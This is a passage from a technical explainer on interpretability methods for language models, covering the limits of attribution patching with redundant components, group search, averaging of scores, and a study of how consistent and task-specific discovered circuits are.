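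The newer results also show that the best method for estimating individual effects may not be the best for choosing a circuit. GIM, for example, finds strong circuits but gives poor estimates for single heads. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns its scores instead of calculating them directly from gradients. On a benchmark measure of how much of the model's performance a circuit recovers, its circuits of heads and MLP layers averaged about 2.0 across four groups of tasks, compared with 1.2 for integrated gradients, and scored higher on all ten tasks.

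The circuit scored 3.29 on a set of easy science questions, and a score of 1 would match the full model. As with GIM's circuits, the high score probably means that the circuit omits parts of the model that work against the right answer. A full explanation would need to include those parts.

### Components that can replace each other

Suppose two components, *a* and *b*, carry the same information, and the model needs only one of them. We can represent this with the metric min(1, *a* + *b*), which rises with the sum but stops at 1. Both components equal 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt.

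| Patch | True effect | Sum of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Noising *a* or *b* | 0 | 0 |
| Noising both | −1 | 0 |
| Denoising *a* or *b* | +1 | +1 |
| Denoising both | +1 | +2 |

In the clean run the sum is 2, so lowering one component to 0 leaves the metric at 1. The slope is zero, so attribution patching correctly estimates no effect. In the corrupted run the sum is 0 and the slope is 1, so the estimate for restoring either component is also exact.

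A researcher who uses only noising would conclude that neither component matters, although removing both destroys the behaviour. Checking the scores with activation patching wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it gives the same result. The QK fix, GradDrop and curvature corrections can't help either, because they reduce error in the estimate of activation patching, and here the estimate has no error.

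The random-set diagnostic would barely detect the pair either. If each run patches a random 1% of the components, only one run in 10,000 includes both *a* and *b*. The expected estimate for *a* is −0.01, which would be too small to distinguish from the noise from other components.

Running both noising and denoising solves this case, but not every case. Suppose the model needs *a* or *b*, and also *c* or *d*:

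> metric = min(1, *a* + *b*) × min(1, *c* + *d*)

All four components are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. Noising any one component has no effect because its partner is still active, and denoising any one has no effect because the other pair is still inactive. Attribution patching correctly estimates each of these effects as zero, even though the four components together account for the entire difference between the prompts.

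### Searching for groups

Patching groups of components would reveal these arrangements, but there are too many groups to try. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. On a 15-token prompt, Pythia-12B has 86,000 attention components, which form about 3.7 billion pairs.

Second derivatives can detect some interactions without patching each pair of components. Zhang and Wang estimate that the number of Hessian-vector products needed to measure the interactions grows with the square of the number of components. Fewer should be enough, because differentiating the estimate for one component gives its second-order interactions with all the others at once. This would find the interaction in *a* × *b*, but not in min(1, *a* + *b*), which is flat around the clean run, so all its derivatives there are zero.

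Methods that change all components together can find redundant parts because they leave the flat region once the components have moved far enough. Suppose integrated gradients lowers *a* and *b* together from 1 to 0. The slope is 0 for the first half of the path, where their sum is at least 1, and 1 for the second half, so it averages 0.5. Each component therefore gets a score of −0.5, and the two scores add up to the joint effect of −1. In the example with four components, each gets −0.25.

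These scores would put all the components on a shortlist, but they don't show how the components work together. The same method gives *a* and *b* a score of −0.5 each whether the metric is *a* × *b*, where the model needs both, or min(1, *a* + *b*), where it needs only one. A researcher has to patch *a* and *b* separately and together to tell the difference.

In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) search directly for important groups of components. They let each component be partly changed, which makes choosing a group a continuous problem that an optimiser can solve, and then convert the result into a list of components. They report finding groups with larger effects than those found by existing methods. A group with a large joint effect can still contain members that add nothing, so researchers would also need to test the effect of leaving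 each one out.

### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz show why the component or feature with the largest effect may not be the one that best represents a concept, even when the effect is exact. They divide an activation into perpendicular parts and prove that, to first order, the effects of patching the parts add up to the effect of patching the whole.

For example, suppose a patch raises both numbers in an activation by 1, and the metric's slopes with respect to them are 3 and −2. Patching the whole activation raises the metric by 1, but patching only the first number raises it by 3. The second effect is larger only because it leaves out the change in the second number, which would lower the metric by 2, so it isn't evidence of how cleanly the first number represents a concept.

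This matters most when a method searches for the part with the largest effect. Distributed alignment search trains a direction in activation space so that patching it produces the desired answer. In one movie-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the learned direction just before the output changed the answer three times as much as replacing the entire input. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the training objective, so that it rewarded matching the effect of replacing the input instead of ever larger effects. Across fourteen models, the learned effects then came close to that target, which suggests that the original objective caused most of the excess.

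Attribution scores don't involve this kind of training, but choosing the highest-scoring features from hundreds of thousands also favours features whose large effects are offset by other features. Comparing the selected features' combined effect with the effect of patching the whole activation can reveal this. If the selected features have a much larger effect, the features left out must be offsetting part of it, and an explanation of the model should include both groups.

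### Prompt pairs and averages

A component whose activation is the same on both prompts gets a score of zero, so the scores can miss part of how a head works. If a head's query is the same on both prompts, patching it has no effect, even though the head depends on it to find the right token. Kramár and colleagues score head outputs separately partly because a head's output can still show that the head matters when its query's score is zero.

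Components can also depend on the exact words in the prompts. Marks and colleagues found that the early layers of Pythia-70M mostly handled specific tokens. They had no reason to expect that part of a circuit to work on new sentences, so they left it out when they measured faithfulness on new data. A circuit that passes such a test may describe well how the model handles agreement in general without showing much about how it recognises the words.

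Averaging scores over prompts makes a list of components less dependent on one choice of words, but opposite effects can then cancel, so Kramár and colleagues take absolute values first. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) applies attribution patching to graph neural networks, which run the same neurons at every node of a graph. It averages a connection's scores over the nodes and then over many graphs, and takes the absolute value only at the end.

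This order didn't cause a problem in their test on a network trained to find shortest paths. The method searched 18,240 connections and recovered the ten-parameter circuit that theory predicts. But ranking the connections by weight size also recovered it, probably because training had penalised unnecessary weights. The result shows that the method can work on graph networks, but it is only weak evidence that the averaging is safe.

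Averaging over token positions creates the same problem in language models. A head might raise the metric by 1 at a name and lower it by 1 at the last word, which averages to zero. Haklay and colleagues score positions separately because circuits that treat every position alike can miss mechanisms that vary between them. They also developed a way to do this when examples have different lengths and their positions don't line up.

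Averaging scores across prompts can hide a component even when positive and negative scores don't cancel out. For example, a component that responds to only one name may have a low average score. Researchers can find such components by looking at the scores for individual prompts.

### How consistent and specific the circuits are

If a circuit describes how a model performs a task, most of its parts should appear across different examples of that task, and removing it should harm performance on that task more than on others. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested both properties on five models and six tasks, including addition, logic, indirect object identification and science questions. It scored components with integrated gradients and with RelP, the method that changes the rules of the backward pass, rather than with plain attribution patching.

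For each of 1,000 examples per task, the study selected the 10% of components with the highest scores. The task's circuit was every component selected in at least half of the examples. Reuse is the share of an example's selected components that are in the task's circuit. If 20 of an example's 25 selected components are in the circuit, reuse is 80%.

To measure specificity, the study set a circuit's activations to zero and recorded the drop in accuracy. The specificity gap is the drop from removing a task's own circuit minus the average drop from removing another task's circuit. If these drops are 50 and 45 percentage points, the gap is 5 points.

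| Components | Method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole MLP layers | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and whole MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP layers were consistent but hardly specific to their tasks. Neuron circuits were much more specific, but very few neurons recurred across examples. This was true for both scoring methods, even though the selected components often differed.

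The larger components lacked specificity partly because of which components the circuits contained. Gemma-2-2B has 234 heads and MLP layers, so a tenth of them is about 23. With integrated gradients, more than nine in ten of the circuit's components in the Gemma models were MLP layers, and Gemma-2-2B has only 26 of those. Removing such a circuit disables most of the model's MLP layers, which would damage performance on almost any task. Replacing activations with their averages instead of zero gave similar results, but this still removes everything specific to the prompt.

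Excluding the shared components didn't reveal task-specific circuits for most tasks. For each pair of tasks, the study ablated only the components that belonged to one of them, which usually damaged the other tasks at least as much as the intended one. The exception was addition, whose own components accounted for 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers. The 17 may do general work that every task requires. If so, they were correctly included in each circuit, but a researcher learns little about any one task from finding them. Editing them to change one behaviour could easily affect others.

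The low reuse of neurons is harder to interpret. The models have between about 229,000 and 350,000 neurons, so even the smallest circuits in the study, with 1% of the neurons, contained more than 2,000 for each example. Earlier work with RelP found that about 200 neurons could be enough to reproduce a behaviour. Most of the neurons in the study's circuits may therefore have had small effects, and small errors or differences between prompts could easily change which ones were included. These large sets of neurons varied between examples, but a core of a few hundred could be more stable.

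The specificity of the neuron circuits also has an exception, since removing the circuit for indirect object identification didn't lower accuracy on that task at all. This is plausible for a task that depends mostly on attention heads, but it means high scores alone don't show that the chosen neurons matter.

In Gemma-2-2B, circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were only slightly more consistent than neuron circuits and about equally specific, with a gap of 28.3% of the model's original accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons. Features may still be easier to interpret, and Marks and colleagues showed with a classifier that removing a few well-chosen ones can usefully change a model's behaviour. But they relied on a person to choose those features, because a high score didn't show whether a feature represented gender or profession.
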